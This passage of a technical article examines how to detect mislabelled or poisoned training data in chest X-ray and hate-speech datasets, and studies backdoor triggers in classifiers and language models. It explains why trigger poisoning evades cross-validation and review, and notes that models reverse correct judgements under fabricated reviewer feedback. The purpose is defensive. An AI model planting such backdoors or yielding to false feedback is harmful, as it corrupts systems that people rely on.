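| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
| 0.025% | 11,982 | 14,978 | 23,965 |

The last row is Abtahi's hypothetical case of 250 poisoned images in a million. The readers took 2.3 hours on average to read the 1,344 X-rays, or about six seconds per image. At that pace, 299 images take half an hour and 11,982 take about 20 hours. These times are rough estimates, and most labels need more thought than "normal" or "abnormal", but a hospital could clearly spare half an hour and might hesitate over 20 hours.

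In those 20 hours, the reviewer could expect to find only about three of the 250 poisoned images, leaving the rest in the training set. Random sampling at such low rates can reveal that a problem exists but can't remove it.

Sampling within groups is much more efficient when the errors are concentrated. Suppose a collection of 100,000 X-rays includes 6,000 from patients under 20, and 300 of these have wrong labels. That is 0.3% of the whole collection, so a reviewer sampling from all patients would need 998 images for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. Among the under-20s the rate is 5%, and 59 images are enough. A developer who doesn't know where to look could take 59 images from every combination of five hospitals, four age groups and two labels, for a total of 2,360 images, or about four hours of review at six seconds each.

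A random sample also gives an estimate of the error rate. If 12 labels out of 300 are wrong, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. In a collection of 100,000 images, that means about 2,300 to 6,900 wrong labels. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many images. If the reviewer finds no errors in 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

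### When reviewers are wrong

Reviewers also reject correct labels. If a reviewer recognises a share s of the wrong labels and mistakenly rejects a share f of the correct ones, the share rejected in the sample is ps + (1 − p)f. Solving for the true rate gives

p = (share rejected − f) / (s − f)

With 4% of labels rejected, s = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the true error rate would be 2.6%. If f were 0.04, the same 12 rejections could come from a collection with no wrong labels. Like false flags in cross-validation, false rejections matter most when errors are rare. In a sample of 2,995, a reviewer who wrongly rejected 5% of correct labels would produce about 150 false alarms, along with the three real errors.

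Radiologists disagree about labels often enough to matter in a human review. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays twice. The lowest agreement score between two readers on any label corresponds to the same answer on about 56 of the 100 images, and the lowest between a reader's first and second answers corresponds to about 63. Readers agreed most on broad, descriptive labels, and inexperienced readers struggled with labels that required interpretation. In Rafferty and colleagues' audit, the two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images.

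Having several readers label each image can help, depending on how the developer combines their answers. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Agreement among individual radiologists ranged from 0.18 for lung nodules to 0.51 for fractures and enlarged hearts. Agreement between two panels of three radiologists, each deciding by majority, was 0.37 for nodules and 0.64 for fractures.

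Counting a fracture as present if any of the three readers saw it raised agreement between panels further, to 0.75. Most disagreements about fractures arise because someone overlooks a subtle one. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung), the same rule reduced agreement from 0.62 to 0.43, because readers disagree about whether a visible shadow should count as abnormal.

*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) describes a careful review by 17 chest radiologists from 10 institutions. Three of them judged each study without knowing one another's answers. They saw the studies in random order, and nobody reviewed more than 300. They did not see the written reports, so an omission in a report could not mislead them.

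However, the reviewers saw the labels a language model had suggested, and chose between agreeing fully, agreeing mostly and disagreeing. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. A reviewer looking for planted errors should ideally label the image before seeing the existing label.

### Patterns that would suggest tampering

An honest mistake and a deliberate change can look identical, so a single wrong label isn't evidence of intent. Several wrong labels are more suspicious if they come from the same source, err in the same direction and concern the same group of patients, since targeted poisoning would produce that pattern.

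Suppose five hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 10 of the 12 wrong labels in a random sample come from one hospital. If every hospital had the same error rate, 10 or more of the 12 would come from a single hospital in only about one sample in 44,000. The concentration is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a program that misreads that hospital's reports could plausibly explain it.

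The direction of the errors alone is weaker evidence of poisoning. In the sample of 2,160 studies, 1,066 of the 1,068 wrong labels for heart size were missed cases and two were false positives. Ordinary reporting habits caused this pattern, but an attacker who wanted a classifier to overlook enlarged hearts would aim for the same one.

A developer can test for tampering by rerunning the original labelling program on the reports. If it produces the same wrong label, the fault is probably in the program or the report. If it produces the right label, something has changed since the first run, and the developer should check for software updates, copying errors and the record of who edited the label file. When clinicians label the X-rays directly, there is no program to rerun, so the edit record matters even more.

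### Active label cleaning

A developer who wants to correct as many labels as possible shouldn't choose images at random. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, use a model's predictions to decide which images people should see first. For an image with one existing label, the score is

score = −log p(given label) − H

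The first term is large when the model gives the existing label a low probability. H is again the entropy of the prediction. Subtracting it moves images the model is unsure about down the list, which is useful because they usually need more reviewers. If three images are labelled "healthy" and the model gives them pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05, their scores are 2.80, 0.24 and −0.15.

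Reviewers then label the first image one at a time until one label has more votes than any other, counting the original label as a vote. A correct label on a clear image needs one review, while an obvious mistake needs two because the first review only produces a tie. Reviewers continue down the list until the budget runs out, and the developer can retrain the model on the corrected labels along the way.

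Bernhardt and colleagues tested this on 26,684 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 that radiologists had since re-read for signs of pneumonia. These X-rays were selected at random, so the re-reading also gives a good idea of the original labels' quality. The radiologists saw pneumonia-like cloudiness in only 367 of the 808 images labelled "pneumonia" (45%), and in 556 of the 6,669 labelled "no finding" (8%). But the two sets of labels don't mean exactly the same thing, since a doctor can diagnose pneumonia partly from symptoms.

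In the test, 12.6% of the labels were wrong, but the experimenters had added more than a third of these errors. The original label for 12,539 images was "consolidation" or "infiltration", which may or may not indicate pneumonia. The experimenters gave 90% of these images the radiologists' answer and a random 10% the opposite answer, which created about 1,250 wrong labels.

When an ordinary network chose the order of review, reaching 90% correct labels took a third as many reviews as in random order. By a rough calculation, going from 12.6% wrong labels to 10% means correcting about 680. If every image were easy to judge, this would take around 6,100 reviews in random order, around 2,000 in the network's order and about 1,400 in a perfect order, so the network did quite well.

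The saving could be smaller on a real collection. The experimenters simulated the reviewers by drawing answers from probabilities based on the earlier re-reading, which leaves out misunderstandings that reviewers share. A model's predictions are also more likely to disagree with the added label flips than with errors that follow a pattern.

Bernhardt and colleagues left the entropy term out of the X-ray test because it had made little difference. They suspect this is because there were only two classes, and a calculation supports this. With two classes and one label per image, both terms depend only on the probability of the given label. Subtracting the entropy therefore doesn't change the order of images whose label the model considers less likely than the alternative. The entropy term matters more when there are several classes or when images have several votes.

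The models ranked the same images they had trained on, so they could have memorised wrong labels and missed the errors. This can happen whenever predictions aren't out-of-fold. Networks first trained on the images without labels ranked the errors better, probably because they memorised fewer wrong labels.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend reviewing the test labels before the training labels. In one of their experiments on photographs, 40% of the labels were wrong, and some images were more prone to errors than others. Two networks scored 69.9% and 65.8% against the correct labels, but against the error-prone labels the better network scored 45.9% and the worse one 46.5%. After reviewers (again simulated) relabelled the top-ranked 20% of the test images, the better network led by 0.6 points, which is enough to identify it as the better one but less than the true difference of 4.1 points.

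### Random and ranked samples

A ranked sample finds more errors, but it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. In another version of the photograph experiment, 40% of the labels were again wrong, this time at random. Among the 10% of images ranked highest, 97.5% had wrong labels. Taking this as the overall rate would overestimate it more than twofold.

If 100 labels in a collection of 10,000 are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Three errors give an estimated error rate of 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.9%. The 300 labels that a model ranks as most likely to be wrong might include 60 of the 100 errors, or almost none if the model has learned to make the same mistakes.

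Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss consistent errors, and that random selection can work better when more labels are wrong than right. They are referring to the whole data set, but the same problem can arise within one group. If nine in ten of the under-20s' pneumonia labels were flipped, the ranking would fail as confident learning does, by putting the correct labels first. A random sample of under-20s would expose the problem quickly, because the images would be chosen without using the model.

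A developer with time for 600 reviews could therefore check the top 300 images on the ranked list and a random sample of 300 from the rest. Reviewing the top-ranked images removes errors. The random sample provides an estimate of how many errors are left, and may reveal a kind that the model doesn't detect. If the sample contains several similar errors, it makes sense to search for more of that kind before reviewing anything else.

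### What regulators ask of developers

The EU AI Act treats most diagnostic classifiers as high-risk because they are medical devices that need approval from an independent body. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they label and clean their data, and to keep their training, validation and test data as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison the training data.

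These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold, addresses label quality mainly through guidance, which isn't legally binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that developers explain how they established the correct answers in their data, including how many clinicians took part and their qualifications. The draft also lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity risks to consider. Federal law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, but it has no specific rule about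 wrong labels.

Neither the EU articles nor the FDA draft sets a maximum share of wrong labels. A developer has to argue that the remaining errors are acceptable for the device's purpose. For a pneumonia classifier, the developer should include separate error rates for missed cases and false positives. Those rates have to come from random samples within each label, because the number of errors corrected in a ranked review doesn't indicate how many remain.

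## Finding wrong labels by human review: hate speech

A reviewer's disagreement with a label is weaker evidence of an error in hate-speech data than in radiology. A radiologist who doubts the label on an X-ray can often check it against a CT scan, but a reviewer of hate-speech data usually has only the comment, and honest reviewers often read the same comment differently. A wrong label planted by an attacker can therefore pass for a sincere opinion.

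### Why a second reader settles less

Reviewers may use a different definition of hate speech from the original annotators. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators re-labelled posts from existing English, French and Greek collections. Their labels often differed from the original ones, especially in French. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the French annotators agreed with one another most. They split between "yes" and "no" on 10% of posts, compared with 22% in Greek and 29% in English. The English and French collections seem to define hate speech more narrowly, while the Greek one covers offensive language in general. A developer who counted every changed label as an error would mostly be counting differences in definition.

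Reviewers still disagree about what counts as hate speech when they are all given the same definition. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), 56 people judged tweets about the European refugee crisis. One group applied Twitter's definition and the other gave a personal opinion, but agreement was very low in both.

Reviewers often lack context too. The same word can be an insult from a stranger or a greeting between friends, and a reviewer who sees only one tweet may not know which it is.

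According to *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), even expert annotators disagree more about hateful posts than about harmless ones. Mentioning a social group also generally raises disagreement, although in hateful posts it makes annotators more likely to agree. Harmless posts that mention a minority therefore attract a good deal of honest disagreement. FABLE relabels this kind of post as abusive, so a few of its planted labels could look like a strict annotator's.

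### What the agreement figures mean

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way, but it is misleading when one label is rare. For *AnimalFarm* (2026), two annotators judged AI-generated images of animal characters and agreed on 96.0% of them. If only about 5% of the labels are "hateful", two people labelling at random at that rate would still agree on about 91%.

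Krippendorff's alpha, the same measure as for the radiologists (0 means chance agreement, 1 perfect agreement), corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from randomly shuffling the same labels among the items. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which is why *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021) uses it. Cohen's kappa (for two annotators) and Fleiss' kappa (for several) correct for chance in a similar way.

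In *AnimalFarm*, alpha was 0.562. With an observed disagreement of 0.04, this gives an expected disagreement of about 0.09, and hence the estimate of 5% "hateful" labels. At that rate, the two annotators disagreed about nearly 60% of the images that at least one of them called hateful. The 96% agreement mainly reflects the harmless images, which made up most of the set and were easy to agree on.

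The next table gives figures for text. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collected three of them from earlier work, and the highest comes from *#MeTooMA* (2019), a dataset of tweets about the MeToo movement.

| Material | Statistic | Agreement | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about the refugee crisis | Alpha | 0.18 to 0.29 | *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* |
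| 20,000 tweets, four-point toxicity scale | Fleiss' kappa | 0.25 | *Modeling subjectivity* |
| Hate speech, judged by researchers who knew the definition | Alpha | 0.38 | *Modeling subjectivity* |
| Wikipedia discussion pages | Alpha | 0.5 | *Modeling subjectivity* |
| English, Greek and French posts | Alpha | 0.54, 0.65 and 0.74 | *Explain the Flag* |
| Tweets about MeToo | Alpha | 0.78 | *#MeTooMA* |

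Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. None of the figures above reaches 0.80. Published values vary even more widely. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports kappas from 0.19 to 0.982 and notes that complicated labelling schemes usually produce lower agreement than a simple yes or no. Many studies don't report agreement.

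Disagreement on this scale can easily hide a small attack. If an attacker flips 1% of the labels and an honest reviewer rejects 20% of the rest, at most about one in 20 rejected labels will be one the attacker flipped.

### Labels on tweets in African American English

Honest annotators can also agree on a wrong label. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied labels on tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. Some expressions that sound rude to outsiders are harmless in AAE. Jigsaw's Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, a score of 95%.

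The researchers used two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. The first has 24,783 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". The second has about 100,000, labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". A separate program estimated from each tweet's words how likely the tweet was to be in AAE. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at about 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. Its correlations with "none" were −0.41 and −0.31.

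These correlations alone don't prove that the labels are wrong. The first collection came from a search for terms in a hate-speech database, so its AAE tweets may be ruder than AAE tweets in general. But almost all the correlations remained when Sap and colleagues left out the tweets containing any one word, so a single common word doesn't explain them. The exception was the weaker correlation with "hateful" in the second collection, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when tweets containing one reclaimed slur were left out.

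They then trained a classifier on each collection. The table compares each classifier's results on AAE tweets and on tweets in English more typical of White Americans. A false positive here is a tweet that the classifier called "offensive" (first collection) or "abusive" (second) but the annotators had labelled differently.

| Training collection | Tweets | Accuracy | False positives, share of tweets with another label |
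|---|---|---|---|
| First | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| First | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Second | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Second | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% |

In the first collection, the classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets even though its false positive rate was five times as high for them. This was possible because the annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets "offensive". The classifier got only 5.7% of AAE tweets wrong, so at most about 12% of them had another label (the error rate divided by the false positive rate, 0.057/0.463). A developer who compared accuracy between the groups would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

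The difference also appeared in new tweets. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average "offensive" score of 39% and White-aligned tweets 19%. In another collection, whose users had stated their race, the scores were 20% for African American users and 13.5% for White users. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets are on average no more toxic in one dialect than in the other, and say that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

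To test whether missing context affects the labels, they asked online workers to judge 1,351 tweets from both collections. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The table shows whether workers thought the AAE tweets could offend anyone.

| Information given | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
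| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

Workers were also less likely to find a tweet personally offensive when they knew the author's likely race (18.0% said "yes", down from 26.9%). The effect of dialect information on this question was smaller and not statistically significant.

The instructions probably caused part of the effect. The informed workers read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, which hints at the expected answer, and some workers may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. The experiment also had no panel of AAE speakers for comparison, so it can't establish how many of the original labels were wrong. But it shows that the labels depend on information the original annotators didn't have.

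The workers who saw only the tweet resemble the annotators a developer would ordinarily hire for a second review. About three-quarters were White, and they lacked the same context that the first annotators lacked. Their review would confirm many labels that better-informed reviewers would reject, and hiring more annotators like them would only make the developer more confident in those wrong labels.

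Nobody attacked these collections, yet the suspect labels lean in one direction and affect one group. That pattern would be a reason to look for tampering in X-ray data, but a developer working with moderation data should first check whether the annotators understood the posts.

### Checking each group separately

Ordinary confident learning can miss errors concentrated in one group. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, propose applying the method to each group separately. They train one model per group, calculate the thresholds from that group's posts alone, and remove the posts that the method flags.

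Suppose 70% of clearly hateful posts target group A and 30% target group B, and annotators missed 10% of those about group A and 40% of those about group B. A well-fitted model that recognises the target scores them about 0.9 and 0.6 respectively. The threshold for "hateful" is the average score of all posts with that label, here 0.83, so ordinary confident learning finds the missed posts about group A and none of those about group B. With separate thresholds, group A's is 0.9 and group B's is 0.6. If the scores scatter evenly around these values, the method finds about half of the missed posts about each group, which is more than before for group B but fewer for group A.

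Li and colleagues tested their method on posts about young adults and posts about seniors from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Every post in the corpus has two labels. The first is the answer to a direct question about whether the post is hate speech. The second is a more careful measure that combines answers about eight aspects of the post, such as whether it humiliates people or incites violence, and leaves out inconsistent annotators. The researchers treated the second label as correct and looked for errors in the first.

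Their method found a significantly larger share of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, with about the same precision. After they removed the flagged posts, fewer hateful posts labelled "not hateful" remained in both groups. The paper presents these results only as charts, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

*Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) reports a simulation in which decoupled confident learning found 82% of the wrong labels in a minority group, compared with 22% for ordinary confident learning and 14% for random selection. In the majority group, decoupled confident learning found 76% and ordinary confident learning found 72%. The simulation suits the decoupled method unusually well, because the best dividing lines for the two groups are almost at right angles and ordinary confident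 learning had to fit both groups with one straight line. Real posts about two groups have more in common, so the gain on them is probably smaller.

The method also requires knowing which group each post concerns, and it leaves each model with fewer examples to learn from. Unusual posts remain a problem because, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, examples from under-represented groups can get low confidence for reasons other than a wrong label.

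A separate model for AAE would probably do little for the AAE tweets, because nearly nine in ten of them were labelled "offensive" in the first collection Sap and colleagues used. If most annotators misread the same expressions, there are too few correct labels to reveal the wrong ones.

### One label or every annotator's label

Researchers disagree about what to do when annotators give different answers. Many settle on a single label. For *#MeTooMA*, a label stood if at least two annotators chose it, and the researchers decided the remaining cases themselves. A single label suits a platform, which has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and it gives reviewers a definite answer to check.

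Others keep every annotator's answer, because a majority vote can discard the answers of the few who understand the post best. If four annotators misread an AAE tweet and one reads it correctly, the majority label is wrong and the correct answer is lost. The personalised models that Ferdinan and Kocoń tested need the individual answers for the same reason.

The choice affects how much a planted answer can change the result. In the next table, each comment has five annotators. In the last column, one of them always answers "hateful" and the other four answer honestly.

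| Honest annotators who find the comment hateful | Measure | Five honest annotators | One planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Chance of a "hateful" majority | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 5% | Average share of "hateful" answers | 5% | 24% |
| 40% | Chance of a "hateful" majority | 32% | 52% |
| 40% | Average share of "hateful" answers | 40% | 52% |

The majority vote almost always outweighs a planted answer on a clearly harmless comment, but a classifier trained on the individual answers would learn a noticeably higher hate-speech score for it. One dishonest person often decides the majority when a comment is disputed. An attacker therefore gains most by answering falsely where honest people disagree, which is also where false answers are hardest to recognise.

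Each annotator's answer is more useful for detection than a single combined label. With the individual answers, a developer can check whether one person gave many of the suspicious ones. The developer can also check whether somebody changed the final labels later, since a label that doesn't match the recorded votes needs an explanation. But anyone who treats every answer as a legitimate opinion has no ground for calling a particular one wrong, so evidence of planting has to come from a pattern over many answers.

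A platform can keep every annotator's answer and still derive one label for its moderation decisions. Keeping the answers takes little storage and preserves the evidence of disagreement. The platform should be cautious about removing annotators who often disagree with the majority, because they may be the only ones who understand a dialect.

### Test items and the choice of reviewers

Platforms can check annotators by mixing test comments into their work. These look like any other comments, but the platform has already settled their labels. They should be clear cases, or honest annotators will fail for holding a reasonable opinion.

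Test items catch annotators who answer carelessly or falsify everything, but they easily miss someone who lies about a single subject. If 2% of the test items concern that subject, an annotator who gets 20 test items has a 67% chance of seeing none about it. A platform worried about attacks on a particular minority should include several comments about that minority, both hateful and harmless, among its test items.

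The people who write the test items can also get the answers wrong. If they had shared the misreadings that Sap and colleagues suspected, annotators who understood AAE would have failed the test and lost their jobs, leaving a more uniform and less accurate workforce. Speakers of the dialect should therefore decide the correct answers for test items in AAE.

Another check is to show an annotator the same comment twice, some time apart, and compare the labels. This requires no agreed answer, so it also works for disputed comments. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* recommends reporting self-consistency checks alongside agreement figures and reports no known earlier use of them in hate-speech work. These checks reveal guessing, but a dishonest annotator who always gives the same false answer will pass.

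Reviewers from the group a post concerns can catch labelling errors that all other reviewers would make. *Modeling subjectivity* describes earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments from the Civil Comments platform to be more toxic than other raters did, so they would presumably reject more labels of "not toxic". Speakers of African American English would probably also reject labels of "offensive" on harmless posts in that dialect.

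Members of a group don't all agree either. The raters whose kappa was 0.25 in the table had all experienced online harassment. It is therefore better to ask several people from the group and compare their answers with other reviewers' answers on the same posts. If the two panels differ mainly on posts about that group, the original labels probably have a systematic fault.

Comparing annotators works best when the platform assigns comments at random, because otherwise an annotator may have a high rate of "hateful" labels only because they got worse comments. Suppose annotators call 15% of comments about some minority hateful on average, and one of them calls 15 out of 50 (30%) hateful. By chance alone, about one annotator in 190 would have a rate at least this high. If the same person is just as strict about every other subject, they probably apply a strict standard overall. A difference limited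 to one subject is more suspicious, but the annotator might belong to the minority and notice insults that others miss. The platform should have people from that minority re-label the disputed comments before treating the original labels as sabotage.

### Language models as second reviewers

Large language models can re-label a whole collection far more cheaply than people can. A model that has never trained on the suspect data also can't have learned a planted pattern from it, which is an advantage over cross-validation.

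*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for two collections: SBIC, which contains social-media posts involving stereotypes, and IHC, which focuses on indirectly expressed hate. The table shows each model's accuracy against the existing labels.

| Model | SBIC | IHC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 76.5% |
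| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 64.7% |

Some of these errors may be due to wrong labels, and newer models may do better. But both collections are public, so the models could have seen the labels during training. The averages also hide large differences between the classes. On IHC, Qwen3-8B recognised 94% of the hateful posts but only 36% of the harmless ones, so as a reviewer it would reject most correct labels of "not hateful".

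Even the better models would reject many correct labels. Suppose 10,000 comments are labelled "hateful" and 5% of those labels are wrong. At its SBIC error rates, GPT-5.1 would reject about 450 of the 500 wrong labels, but also about 2,120 correct ones. Fewer than one in five rejected labels would actually be wrong. The rejections would still help in choosing which comments people should read first, because they narrow 10,000 comments to about 2,570 and keep nine-tenths of the wrong labels.

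Older experiments suggest that a model's labels depend on how the request is worded. Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, told four models to answer as an annotator with a given identity, such as Black or Muslim, and then as one without that identity. Between 1.7% and 12.4% of the labels changed, depending on the model, the identity and the dataset, though some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs. A changed answer isn't necessarily closer to what members of the group think, so a model with an assigned identity is a poor replacement for reviewers from that group.

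Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Hate Personified* that models also respond to being told that a certain percentage of people labelled the post hateful. If a platform includes the number of user reports in its request, false reports could therefore influence the model's judgement. The request should leave out this number and, as with human reviewers, the existing label. Lu and colleagues also found that fabricated feedback from a supposed human reviewer can make models reverse correct judgements, so developers should record the model's first answer before anyone comments on it.

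## Poisoned examples that pass both checks

A poisoned example gets past cross-validation if the models have learned to predict its label. It gets past human review if the label looks right, or if there are so few such examples that no reviewer sees one.

### When the models have learned the trigger

Suppose a training set of 10,000 comments contains 100 abusive ones labelled "not hateful". If nothing sets them apart from other abusive comments, a model that is right 90% of the time will contradict about 90 of these labels. Now suppose all 100 contain a rare word that appears nowhere else. In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on about 80 of them and can learn to associate the word with the label "not hateful". If the models apply this rule to 95% of the held-out comments containing the word, cross-validation flags only about five of the 100.

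Confident learning has the same weakness because it starts from the same predictions. The more effective a trigger is, the harder it is to detect with cross-validation. Using more folds makes this slightly worse, since each model then trains on more of the poisoned comments. Leaving out one annotator at a time would expose most of the poisoned labels if a single person had supplied all 100.

Anyone who read these comments would see at once that the labels are wrong, because the text is still openly abusive, but a reviewer has to find them first. If 100 of 10,000 comments are poisoned, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. With 100 in a million, the same chance requires a sample of nearly 30,000.

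### Flips and triggers compared

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label flips with triggers on two collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Both have ten classes, and they used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the whole training set. For flips, they gave the chosen images a random wrong label. For triggers, they put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner and changed the label to one fixed class.

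The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images at the lowest and highest rates. Trigger success is the share of test images from other classes that the classifier assigned to the fixed class when they carried the square. The last column gives the lowest value across all three rates.

| Images | Classifier | No poisoning | Flips, 5% | Flips, 20% | Trigger, 5% | Trigger, 20% | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
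| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 89.8% | 98.6% |
| Digits | Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 81.3% | 79.1% | 83.3% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 96.7% |
| Clothing | Linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.7% | 76.2% | 73.4% | 99.3% |
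| Clothing | Random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 99.2% |

Flips lowered the two linear classifiers' accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Triggers mostly lowered it by less than one point, although the support vector machine lost 3.3 points on clothing at the highest poisoning rate. Khan and Abusaqer conclude that flips show up in ordinary accuracy but triggers largely don't.

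The random forest, which combines 100 decision trees, is an exception to this contrast. Flips never lowered its accuracy by more than 0.8 points, so a developer watching its accuracy would have noticed neither attack. This agrees with the theory for random flips. With 20% of labels spread over nine wrong classes, the right label still outnumbers each wrong one by about 36 to 1. The linear classifiers probably lost accuracy because they fitted individual errors.

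The experiments did not include cross-validation, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what it would find for logistic regression on clothing images, assuming that models trained on four-fifths of the data do about as well as the full one. At the 5% rate, 400 training images are poisoned. With flips, cross-validation would flag around 1,830 images, of which about 390 (21%) would have planted labels. With triggers, it would flag around 1,360, of which only about 13 (1%) would be poisoned. In the trigger case, a reviewer would do better to sample at random, since 5% of the whole training set is poisoned.

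These were easy conditions for the attacker. The square is always in the same place, in a corner that is usually blank, and even the lowest rate means hundreds of poisoned images. At that rate, a reviewer who looked at 59 random images would probably see a 7 labelled "0" with a white square beside it.

### Altered examples whose labels are right

An attacker can avoid this risk by leaving the labels correct. The attack on single misogynistic comments could work this way. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured how much weaker an attack on a whole phrase becomes when the labels must be correct. They trained language models on ten datasets of roughly 500 examples each, five about sentiment and five about toxicity. The aim was to make the models judge any text containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive or harmless.

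The researchers tested the models on 13 other tasks, including hate-speech detection, using negative or abusive texts into which they had inserted the phrase. After training with 100 mislabelled examples, a model got 92.8% of these texts wrong. With correctly labelled examples, it got 55.6% wrong after training with 100, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. People also use the phrase in ordinary writing, so abuse that happened to include it would get through even if its author didn't know about the attack.

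Many of the correctly labelled examples were only mildly positive. A reviewer might hesitate over some of them, but would have no wrong label to correct. Poisoned images are no easier to spot. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, Meta-Sift, in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content and unchanged labels.

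Re-labelling is therefore the wrong test for this kind of poisoning. A reviewer has to check whether somebody has altered the example, which may mean comparing it with the original scan or post. Cross-validation is not much better, because a model that has learned the task will usually predict the example's correct label.

### Whether 100 to 500 examples are always enough

Abtahi claims that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough for any size of data set and every kind of poisoning. If that were true, neither check would be much use on a large collection. The claim rests mainly on five papers.

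Only one of them is plainly about the size of the data set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that planting a backdoor took a nearly constant number of poisoned documents across these sizes, and saw the same pattern in fine-tuning (later training for particular tasks). They present this as the first such demonstration, so the earlier papers on language models presumably hadn't shown it.

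Wan and colleagues also studied language models and trigger phrases. Their 100 examples made up about 2% of a training set of some 5,000, so their result is weak evidence about a collection of a million. Abtahi also cites them for an attack on training shared between institutions, but in their main experiments they trained each model on one pooled data set. A third paper, by Rando and Tramèr, is about backdoors in language models trained on human feedback.

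The evidence for medical images is weaker. Abtahi cites BadNets, the early demonstration of triggers in images, to support the claim that attacking a network takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images, whether it was trained on 10,000 images or a million. The accompanying table attributes this to standard photograph collections and "some medical imaging datasets", which it does not name. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the table cites a 2018 paper, which predates them.

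None of this supports the claim for plain label flips. A note to Abtahi's table defines success as how often the model misbehaves on inputs that contain the trigger, so every success rate in the table measures a backdoor attack.

The difference arises because a classifier's score follows the share of positive labels among similar training examples. If a trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, every training example that contains it has the attacker's label. Adding a million clean examples doesn't change that share, because none of them contains the trigger.

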